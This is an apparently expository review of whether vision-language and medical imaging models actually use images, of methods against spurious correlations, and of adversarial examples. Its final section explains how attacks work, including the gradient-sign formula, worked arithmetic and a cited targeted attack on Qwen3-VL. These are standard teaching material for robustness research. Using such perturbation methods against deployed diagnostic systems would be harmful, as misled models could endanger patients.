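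Benchmark designers commonly screen out questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories under this instruction than when the image was missing but the prompt didn't mention it, so the screening probably lets some of these questions through.

The study shows that the models often made up an image when they should have asked for one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) extends this test to blank images, wrong images of the same kind and unrelated images. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models ignore the images they receive. A model that can guess an answer from the wording of a question may still use the image when there is one.

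*PathoJev* (2026) shows that a model can score well without images and still use them when they are provided. It tested versions of a pathology model with 9 and 27 billion parameters. On one benchmark, both scored about 95 per cent with the images. Without them, the smaller version fell to 62.1 per cent and the larger only to 86.2. A separate set of questions paired identical statements with slides for which the statement was true or false. Both versions could tell the slides apart about equally well, with AUCs of 0.728 and 0.729, compared with 0.511 for a model that saw only the text. The larger version therefore seems better at guessing without the images, but no worse at using them.

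Refusals also make the comparison harder to interpret. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from the Italian medical exam with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2 to 55.3 per cent, while GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points. They interpret the large drop as evidence that GPT-4o relied on the images, but also report that it lost points largely because it declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show how the model would have used a real one.

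### Changing the options as well as the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, put six models through stress tests. Several used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored as follows.

| Change to the questions | Text only (%) | With image (%) |
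|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Options reordered | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Without the image, GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as chance on the original questions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so the advantage must have depended on the particular set of options, perhaps because these published questions were in GPT-5's training data. The effect of reordering is weaker evidence because it amounts to ten questions out of 175.

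Gu and colleagues stress how fragile these scores are, but the last row is also encouraging, because it shows that GPT-5 got much more from the images than removing them from the original questions would suggest. With irrelevant options, the text alone did not help, and adding the image raised the score by 71 points, compared with only 29 on the original questions. Some of this could be memory of published images and their diagnoses.

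In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. The researchers attribute the fall to brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. If GPT-5 had ignored the images, however, it would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17 per cent. It followed the new image about half the time, which shows that it was using the image, although this is a poor result for a diagnostic tool.

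### Swapping the X-ray and keeping the question

Removing the image tests a model on input it should rarely receive. A better test always includes an ordinary image and varies what it shows. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on eight openly available systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most were about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia.

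After each question about a finding, the researchers asked it again with another patient's X-ray. In one version the new X-ray had the same label as the original, and in the other it had the opposite label, which reversed the correct answer. A system that reads the finding from the image should keep its correct answers in the first version and reverse them in the second. Two language models that received only the text served as controls, and a simple classifier that received only the image served as a reference.

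| System | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers changed, same label (%) | Correct answers changed, opposite label (%) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
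| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | Unstable |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |

The image-only classifier's accuracy applies only to the questions about findings. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that received the X-rays, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes had little to do with the finding. Even the systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers after the label reversed and made those answers wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues set the rule for sorting the systems before they ran the opposite-label swap, and the rule sorted them the same way on a second collection of X-rays.

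Accuracy could not have separated the three behaviours, because it depends on how many questions have "yes" as their answer. If that share is p, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

where sensitivity is the share of "yes" cases that a system gets right and specificity the share of "no" cases. A system that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its accuracy is simply p. In one block of 452 questions the finding was always present, and such a system scores 100 per cent. The text-only version of MedGemma, which answered "yes" to over 90 per cent of the questions about findings, scored 91.8 there and beat every multimodal system that used the image. In another block, where 650 of 1,400 answers were "yes", it scored 46.4, and answering "no" every time would have scored 53.6.

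Averaging sensitivity and specificity removes this advantage, so any constant answer scores 50 per cent. On the questions that needed the image, LLaVA-Med scored 50.0 by this measure and Mistral 48.9. These scores show that both models were useless on those questions, but only the swaps show that one never reacts to the image, while the other changes its answers without regard to the finding.

The same effect can distort comparisons with doctors. On 200 cases, half of which had the finding, two radiologists scored 86.0 and 82.0 per cent, and the systems scored between 50.0 and 73.0 per cent. On 80 cases that all had the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8 and 81.3 per cent, and LLaVA-Med scored 100 per cent.

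Swapping the image does not show which part of it matters, because X-rays with opposite labels may also differ in other findings, tubes and wires, or the type of scan. The scanner rule at the first of the two hypothetical hospitals would easily pass the swap test. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5 to 33.5 per cent of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image. Covering an equal area in a corner changed 3.0 to 9.8 per cent.

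In the same test, the radiologists also kept many of their correct answers when the region was covered. One changed 38.4 per cent of them and another only 13.3 per cent. Much of the evidence can lie outside the marked box, and when two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, one rated only 58 accurate and the other only 47. So a system that keeps its answer when the marked region is covered may be relying on something irrelevant or on real signs elsewhere in the chest. The image-only classifier, the most accurate system on the questions about findings, changed only 6.3 per cent of its answers, and this test cannot show which explanation is right.

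### Erasing only the lesion

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed less of the image and used newer models. They tested nine commercial systems, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on images from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. For each of 219 images with a lesion, they used software to fill in the lesion to match its surroundings. They used the same software to make a control image by filling in a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion untouched.

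Gurram and colleagues included the control edit because editing software can leave traces, and a model might answer "absent" whenever it detects them. They measured how much more often a model answered "absent", or referred the case, after the lesion was removed than after the control edit. This difference is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and for one that reacts only to editing.

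All nine models had a gap of 27 to 47 percentage points, so their answers depended partly on the lesion. They answered correctly for 82.9 to 88.8 per cent of the original images. But they still reported the lesion in 41.1 to 61.6 per cent of the images from which it had been erased, compared with 9.0 to 30.9 per cent of unedited images without a lesion. None reported a finding in a blank image. At least for yes-or-no questions, that is an improvement on the inventions that Asadi and colleagues recorded, though the questions were different and a blank image is easier to notice than a missing one.

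Some of the erasures may have been incomplete, since specialists who reviewed 36 of them accepted only 20. On those 20, the nine models still reported the lesion 43.3 per cent of the time, so leftover traces do not seem to explain the whole effect. With so few images, the true figure could plausibly be between 32 and 56 per cent. The models may be responding to what usually accompanies a lesion, or to the question itself.

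Results with everyday pictures are more encouraging. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models and 153 people the same 960 questions about images, mostly with two options. People who read the question first and could look as long as they liked were right 81.0 per cent of the time. Six models did better, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The models that process the image and the question together tended to fail on the same items as people who had looked carefully, and the overlap was greater than accuracy alone would predict. A model that answered from the text would probably not share the mistakes of people studying the picture. This is still indirect evidence, and Kang and colleagues do not infer that people and models see in the same way.

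### Confidence and firmness

A doctor who uses such a model has only one X-ray and one answer, and can't run a swap test on every patient. The model's confidence may not help either, because in the experiments by Lotfinia and colleagues it was lower for correct answers based on the right evidence. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3 per cent in correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered, and 93.5 per cent in those that did not.

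Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested another signal, how firmly a model defends its answer. They used the 60 Italian exam questions with either the real image or a blank one. When they asked the model whether it was sure, it changed 62.5 per cent of its answers with the real image and 51.8 per cent with the blank. When they claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4 and 98.1 per cent. The model did not defend its answers noticeably more firmly when it had the real image.

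In 35 of the 60 cases, the model's response included a warning that the image was blank, but 29 of those responses still went on to give a confident answer. A user who reads the whole response would at least see the warning. The experiment is small and most of its figures come from one model, but its results do not support the common habit of testing an answer by asking "are you sure?".

### Traces of the camera and the scanner

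In all these experiments, a person could see what the researchers had changed, but models can also pick up evidence that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. A simple classifier given these numbers can predict much better than chance how a photograph was compressed and what kind of camera took it.

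Stojnić and colleagues trace this ability to the training data. For instance, photographs of football tend to use longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so information about the lens helps predict the subject. To test this explanation, they recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and varied how strongly the compression setting correlated with the object in the picture. When there was no correlation, a network trained on the pictures could hardly detect the setting. As the correlation grew stronger, the network became better at detecting the setting and also at recognising the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. It did worse on ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures with the same artificial correlation.

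The researchers also tested whether these traces affect recognition. They classified each test picture by the training pictures most similar to it, and varied which training pictures shared its compression setting. Accuracy was higher when pictures of the right object shared the setting than when pictures of other objects did. In ordinary collections, compression is only weakly correlated with subject, so the traces probably do less harm there than in the artificial experiments. Detecting them can also be useful, and partly explains why some encoders are good at spotting AI-generated images.

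Medical scanners also leave traces in their images, even when they are the same product. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four scanners of one make and model that send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting sound. The scanners differed in noise, laser energy and broken sensors. Two of them had been used to image patients with and without peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. After the visible differences were corrected, a network still identified the scanner perfectly from a whole image. Its AUC was 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1 per cent of the image.

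They then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how strongly it correlated with the scanner in the training data. In one version the correlation was −0.5. In a sample split equally between ill and healthy patients and between the two scanners, this means one machine scanned three quarters of the ill patients and a quarter of the healthy ones. The resulting network did well on test patients with the same correlation and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. When scanner and disease were perfectly correlated in training, the network diagnosed patients by the scanner alone.

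A network trained on data without the correlation performed about equally well on both scanners and on every test set. Saliency maps suggested that it relied mainly on the tissue, while the biased networks relied increasingly on areas above the skin and at the edges, where the scanners' noise is easiest to see. The images still contained enough information to identify the scanner, but this network does not seem to have used it.

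## Methods for reducing reliance on spurious features

When Bender and colleagues trained a network on data in which scanner and disease were uncorrelated, the network seems to have relied on the tissue. Developers can rarely collect data balanced for everything that might mislead a model, but they can instead change the training procedure, retrain part of the finished model or select the training examples more carefully. All these methods require some information about what could go wrong, though some require more than others.

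### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of cases where a spurious feature misleads the model hardly affects the result. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, choose the parameters

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

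where g is a group, n_g is the number of training examples in it, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In the two-hospital example, the groups are the four combinations of diagnosis and scanner. The lung-sign rule does far better in its worst group than the scanner rule, so group-robust training favours the lung sign, even with only the first hospital's records. The second hospital has the same four groups in different proportions, and a model's average loss over any mixture of groups can't exceed its loss on the worst one.

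The developer must know which group each training example belongs to, but not the groups of new cases. Large networks cause a further difficulty because they can fit almost every training example, which leaves hardly any loss to minimise in any group. Sagawa and colleagues found this with the usual settings on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95 per cent of the waterbirds were on a water background, the celebrity hair-colour task, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. On hair colour, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1 per cent with either kind of training.

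Group-robust training worked when early stopping or another measure kept the networks from fitting every training example. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0 per cent on birds, 88.3 on hair colour and 77.7 on contradictions. Average accuracy was one to four points lower than with ordinary training at the usual settings. On the image tasks, stopping ordinary training early lowered worst-group accuracy, to 6.7 per cent on birds. A network that can't fit every example can still achieve a low average loss if most of its errors fall in the smallest group.

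Models also generalise less well on small groups. In one group-robust bird model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. The smallest group has 56 pictures and the largest has 3,498, so the smallest group's added term is about eight times as large.

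### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier typically turns a picture into a list of numbers, which its last layer combines into a score with a weighted sum. A network that relies on backgrounds might have failed to learn what birds look like, or its last layer might give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested these explanations with the bird pictures in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

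Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on pictures with mixed backgrounds, but 94.0 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, although it had never seen one on a mismatched background. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped, but they found similar results on other tasks without this pretraining.

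Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. Its worst-group accuracy was compared with that of other methods, including ordinary training on a random subset of the data with equal groups. In the toxicity task, which involved classifying online comments, the spurious features were mentions of religion, gender and similar attributes.

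| Task | Ordinary training (%) | Equal-group subset (%) | Group-robust training (%) | Last layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Hair colour | 46.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Contradiction | 65.9 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Toxicity | 55.6 | not reported | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group-robust training and needed group labels only for the small set. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than with ordinary training.

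The method fails if the network never learned the useful feature. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle when the digit predicted it perfectly in training, but it could when the correlation was 99 per cent.

Last-layer retraining gave less encouraging results on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images to make a balanced set for retraining. On images without a patch, retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent but lowered it on benign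 ones from 94.3 to 77.7. The average of the two rose only from 79.3 to 81.8. Malignant cases made up 12 per cent of the training data and half of the balanced set, so much of the apparent gain could come from a greater tendency to classify lesions as malignant. Lowering the threshold for a malignant classification might have had a similar effect.

Le and colleagues also inferred from heatmaps of a few examples that some units in the retrained model responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This is weak evidence, but if they are right, a new last layer can't separate the lesion from the patch in those units.

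### Predictors that hold across environments

Group-robust training requires somebody to name the spurious feature. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires only that the data come from several known environments, such as hospitals. It looks for features Φ and a final classifier w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w also minimises R_e(w′∘Φ) over all w′ in every environment e

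and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition means that the same classifier must be the best one for these features everywhere. A portable scan indicates a different probability of illness at each of the two hospitals, so no single classifier based on the scanner is best at both, whereas the lung sign indicates the same probability at both. The condition therefore rules out the scanner and permits the lung sign, even if nobody suspected the scanner.

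Invariant risk minimization can't detect a spurious correlation that is equally strong in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that in a certain class of linear problems the method needs more environments than there are spurious features. It also showed that in nonlinear problems the method can fail badly unless the new cases are sufficiently similar to the training data. The method's exact condition is hard to compute, so developers usually replace it with a penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that even in very simple problems this version can select a predictor that is not invariant.

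Large networks again weaken the method, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any environment and so meets the condition whatever features it uses. The condition can also rule out useful features. If the illness is much rarer in one environment, such as a screening programme, the best classifier based on the lung sign differs between environments, even though the sign is no less reliable there.

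### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared invariant risk minimisation and other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image collections. Each collection contained several environments, such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method with the same care and tested the models on an environment left out of training. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

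The example of the two hospitals suggests one reason. If a developer pools the records from both, 700 of the 1,000 ill patients and 300 of the 1,000 healthy ones have portable scans. On the pooled data, the scanner rule is 70 per cent accurate and the lung-sign rule 85 per cent. The most accurate rule that uses both features gives every patient the same diagnosis as the lung sign. The varied data have already solved the problem, so a special procedure would add little.

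Ordinary training is still not always good enough when a spurious correlation dominates the data. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it did somewhat worse than the other methods on one task and much worse on the rest. But training on a subset with equal numbers of examples from each group, which uses no special algorithm, closed most of the gap on the bird and hair-colour tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite Idrissi and colleagues (2021), who found that careful tuning makes such simple methods competitive, and Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who found that the features learned in ordinary training are about as useful as those from group-robust training. Knowing which group each example belongs to seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

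Some methods are designed to work without group labels. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the model got wrong, on the assumption that many of them contradict the spurious correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7 per cent in classifying birds and 81.1 per cent in classifying hair colour. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods still use examples with group labels to choose their settings.

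### Selecting the training data

Cutting every group to the same size is a simple form of data curation, but it can discard most of the data. It leaves 224 of the 4,795 bird pictures and about 5,500 of the 162,770 celebrity pictures. The billions of captioned images used to train vision-language models are too many to label by group, so curators filter them by more general measures, such as how well a caption fits its image.

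In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Each model classifies a picture by choosing the description that matches it best, with no further training for the task. The researchers measured overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other tasks. The first was classifying hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute. The second, UrbanCars, was telling city cars from country cars in composite pictures with two spurious attributes, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. They then calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

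| Correlated with accuracy | ImageNet | One spurious attribute | Two spurious attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but size hardly predicted accuracy when two attributes misled the model. A differently worded set of descriptions raised the measure of this relationship from 0.05 to 0.19. When two models differed only in size, the larger did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13. The larger model scored an average of 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, but the results are too mixed to conclude that greater size reduces accuracy.

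Choosing a model by its ImageNet score would be a poor way to reduce reliance on spurious features. Three models with scores between 83.0 and 85.0 per cent had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 per cent on UrbanCars.

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion images, averaged 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two groups of models also differ in design. Their other results suggest that curation can help a great deal with one spurious correlation and not at all with another. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and models trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection of the same size, both averaged 62.0 per cent on UrbanCars. On hair colour, the models trained on DataComp-1B scored 81.1 per cent, compared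 with 52.7 per cent for those trained on CommonPool-1B.

There is less evidence about larger models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answer in text and sometimes mistakenly report an object because its usual background is present. In one version of its method, a language model suggests background cues for each object, and a detector looks for them in the pictures. Further training then preserves the vision-language model's correct answers on pictures of the object without these cues, and makes it less likely to report the object when only the cues are present. The method reduced these errors, usually without lowering overall performance.

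The best commercial models also remain vulnerable. All nine that Gurram and colleagues tested often reported lesions that editing software had erased. But these tests did not compare models by size, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern found below 3.6 billion parameters continues in larger models.

### Searching for unsuspected correlations

Developers who don't know which features may be spurious can examine the data before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT&health (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine*.

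G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the tool also corrects for chance. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table that the medical model will receive. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't exploit a useful attribute that leaves no trace in its input.

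At the first hospital, half of the patients are ill, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing the scanner reduces it to 0.47 bits, which gives the scanner a utility of 0.53. The lung sign has a utility of 0.40. If both are easy to detect, the tool will flag both, and only someone who knows medicine can tell which one is a sign of disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the results as hypotheses for experts to judge.

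The researchers tested the tool on 25,331 skin-lesion images. The year of the image and its original height and width had the highest combined scores, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of about 0.87. These attributes probably reveal the camera or the clinic, and the separate model could detect them even after the researchers resized all the images. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero.

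To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added a similarly predictive artificial mark to the training images, then reversed its relation to the diagnosis in testing. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but it shows that a weak correlation can do considerable damage.

G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. ICT&health gives the example of a cancer clinic that often put rulers in its photographs. The records of the skin-lesion images have no entry for rulers, so G-AUDIT could detect this problem only indirectly, through a recorded attribute such as image size that also differs between clinics.

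*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for records by using one model to describe the images used to test another. The tool examines vision-language models that search for images. It captions every image in a collection, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and compares how often each appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. When the researchers used one model to search a set of faces for "person", the share of images described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher in the top results than in the whole set. Of the 15 associations they could check on a second set of faces, 14 had the same direction as in the first.

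The captioning model may itself be biased. Suppose it mentions smiling in 60 per cent of the pictures that show it and 10 per cent of those that don't. If smiling is 20 percentage points more common in the top results, the captions will show a difference of (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points, which is too small but in the right direction. This calculation assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rates in the top results as elsewhere, which may not hold if both models learned the same stereotype from similar data.

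A classifier using 16 of the descriptions that the tool found could predict which images would rank in the top 5 per cent, with an average AUC of 0.93 across four collections. So the descriptions are closely associated with the ranking, but some may be good reasons for it. Parent and colleagues accept that the tool doesn't determine whether an association is harmful and that it depends on caption quality. Captions are also unlikely to mention compression settings or the noise of a particular scanner, both of which networks can detect.

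### Features that nobody has identified

These methods can correct only for a feature that a person or a tool has identified, or for a shift that the data already contain. Group-robust training requires the developer to specify the feature. Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the correlation does not hold, and invariant risk minimisation needs data from environments across which the correlation varies. Filtering a huge dataset may weaken a correlation that nobody has noticed, but the developer can't tell whether it has without testing for that correlation.

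Correcting for a known spurious feature can increase reliance on an unknown one. Li and colleagues (2023), who created UrbanCars, found that methods that reduced reliance on one of its spurious attributes often increased reliance on the other. An auditor can check for this by swapping or editing images, but only for features the auditor thinks to change. A hospital that has corrected its model for scanner type can reasonably expect fewer scanner-related errors, but it still needs to test the model when it buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different group of patients.

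## Adversarial fragility: what it is and why it arises

An attacker can alter an X-ray deliberately to mislead a model, unlike a hospital whose X-rays change because it buys a new scanner. The alterations needed may be too small for a person to notice. The sceptic's premise about fragility depends on this possibility.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Let f be a classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ for which

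‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

although the true label has not changed. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a particular wrong label. The number ε limits the size of the change. For images, researchers most often measure size by the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker move every value up or down by as many as 8 steps.

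The formula does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within 8/255 that fooled one model often also changed what people saw. Standard benchmarks count such cases as model failures.

Whether an input counts as adversarial depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) defines a threat model for software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. She may know the whole classifier, or only its type and the features it uses. She can easily add keywords to a file, but removing them may break it, so the threat model allows only additions,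 up to a fixed number, instead of using a pixel limit such as 8/255.

### Noise, distribution shift and poisoning

Random noise is far less harmful than an adversarial change of the same size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a neural network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

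Distribution shift affects a whole population of cases, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change to a single case. A model can therefore do well at every hospital and still have an adversarial example close to almost every X-ray.

Tampering with training data, known as poisoning, alters the model itself. *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates an input to a trained model. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, so they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

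### The discovery

By 2004, researchers knew that spammers could defeat simple linear filters by adding harmless words to their messages. Many hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist such attacks. Biggio and colleagues tested several on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. An attacker who knew a linear classifier completely could nearly always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on 100 files and plan the attack against that did only slightly worse.

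Neural networks at first appeared much harder to evade because the attack's search was weak. The attack followed the slope of the classifier's score, but the network's score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. It succeeded far more often when Biggio and colleagues also steered it towards files that resembled harmless ones.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, and got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to classify randomly chosen pictures as ostriches after changes that were hard to see. The examples also transferred between models. A smaller network misclassified 20.3 per cent of digits altered to fool another network, but made no errors on digits altered with random noise about one and a half times as large. Some examples also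 fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so they could not be accidents of one training run.

### The gradient-sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. An attacker without white-box access can compute the gradient on a substitute model and rely on the altered image fooling the target model too.

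Suppose a linear classifier takes in a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, adds the results and a constant, and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A certain picture scores 1.5. The attacker raises each value that has a negative weight by 8/255 and lowers each one that has a positive weight by the same amount, assuming that none is already at the end of its range. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0006, but together they lower it by

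3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

The score is now −0.43, and the picture is no longer a dog.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035

so random changes would have to move the score by 43 times the typical amount to reverse the answer. The worst-case shift grows with the number of pixels and the random one only with its square root, which is why tests with random noise say so little about attacks.

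Goodfellow and colleagues measured this effect on images of real digits. Their attack changed each pixel's value by a quarter of its range, which left the digits readable to people. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent before the attack and 99 per cent after it. A neural network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training such networks on randomly altered digits hardly helped, as they still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the adversarial images.

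Later attacks take many small steps and return to the permitted range whenever they leave it. Current models remain vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used changes of at most 4/255 to make the vision-language model Qwen3-VL name an object of their choice, confirm its presence and deny that the original object was there. This worked in 38 per cent of trials, though they had white-box access and their changes did not have to survive compression.

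### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, although researchers had first suspected extreme nonlinearity. Developers build networks mostly from parts that behave linearly, because these are easier to train, so small effects add up much as they do in the linear classifier. Models trained for the same task also learn similar weights, which would explain transfer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a much less linear kind of model.

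*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing where a network's response bends between a picture and its adversarial version. The two pictures did not lie on the same straight piece, and the response bent more often in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the linear account. Small effects might still mostly add up across several bends, so the arithmetic of the example may remain roughly right. But even if the network were perfectly linear, that would not explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see.

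### Predictive features that people do not perceive

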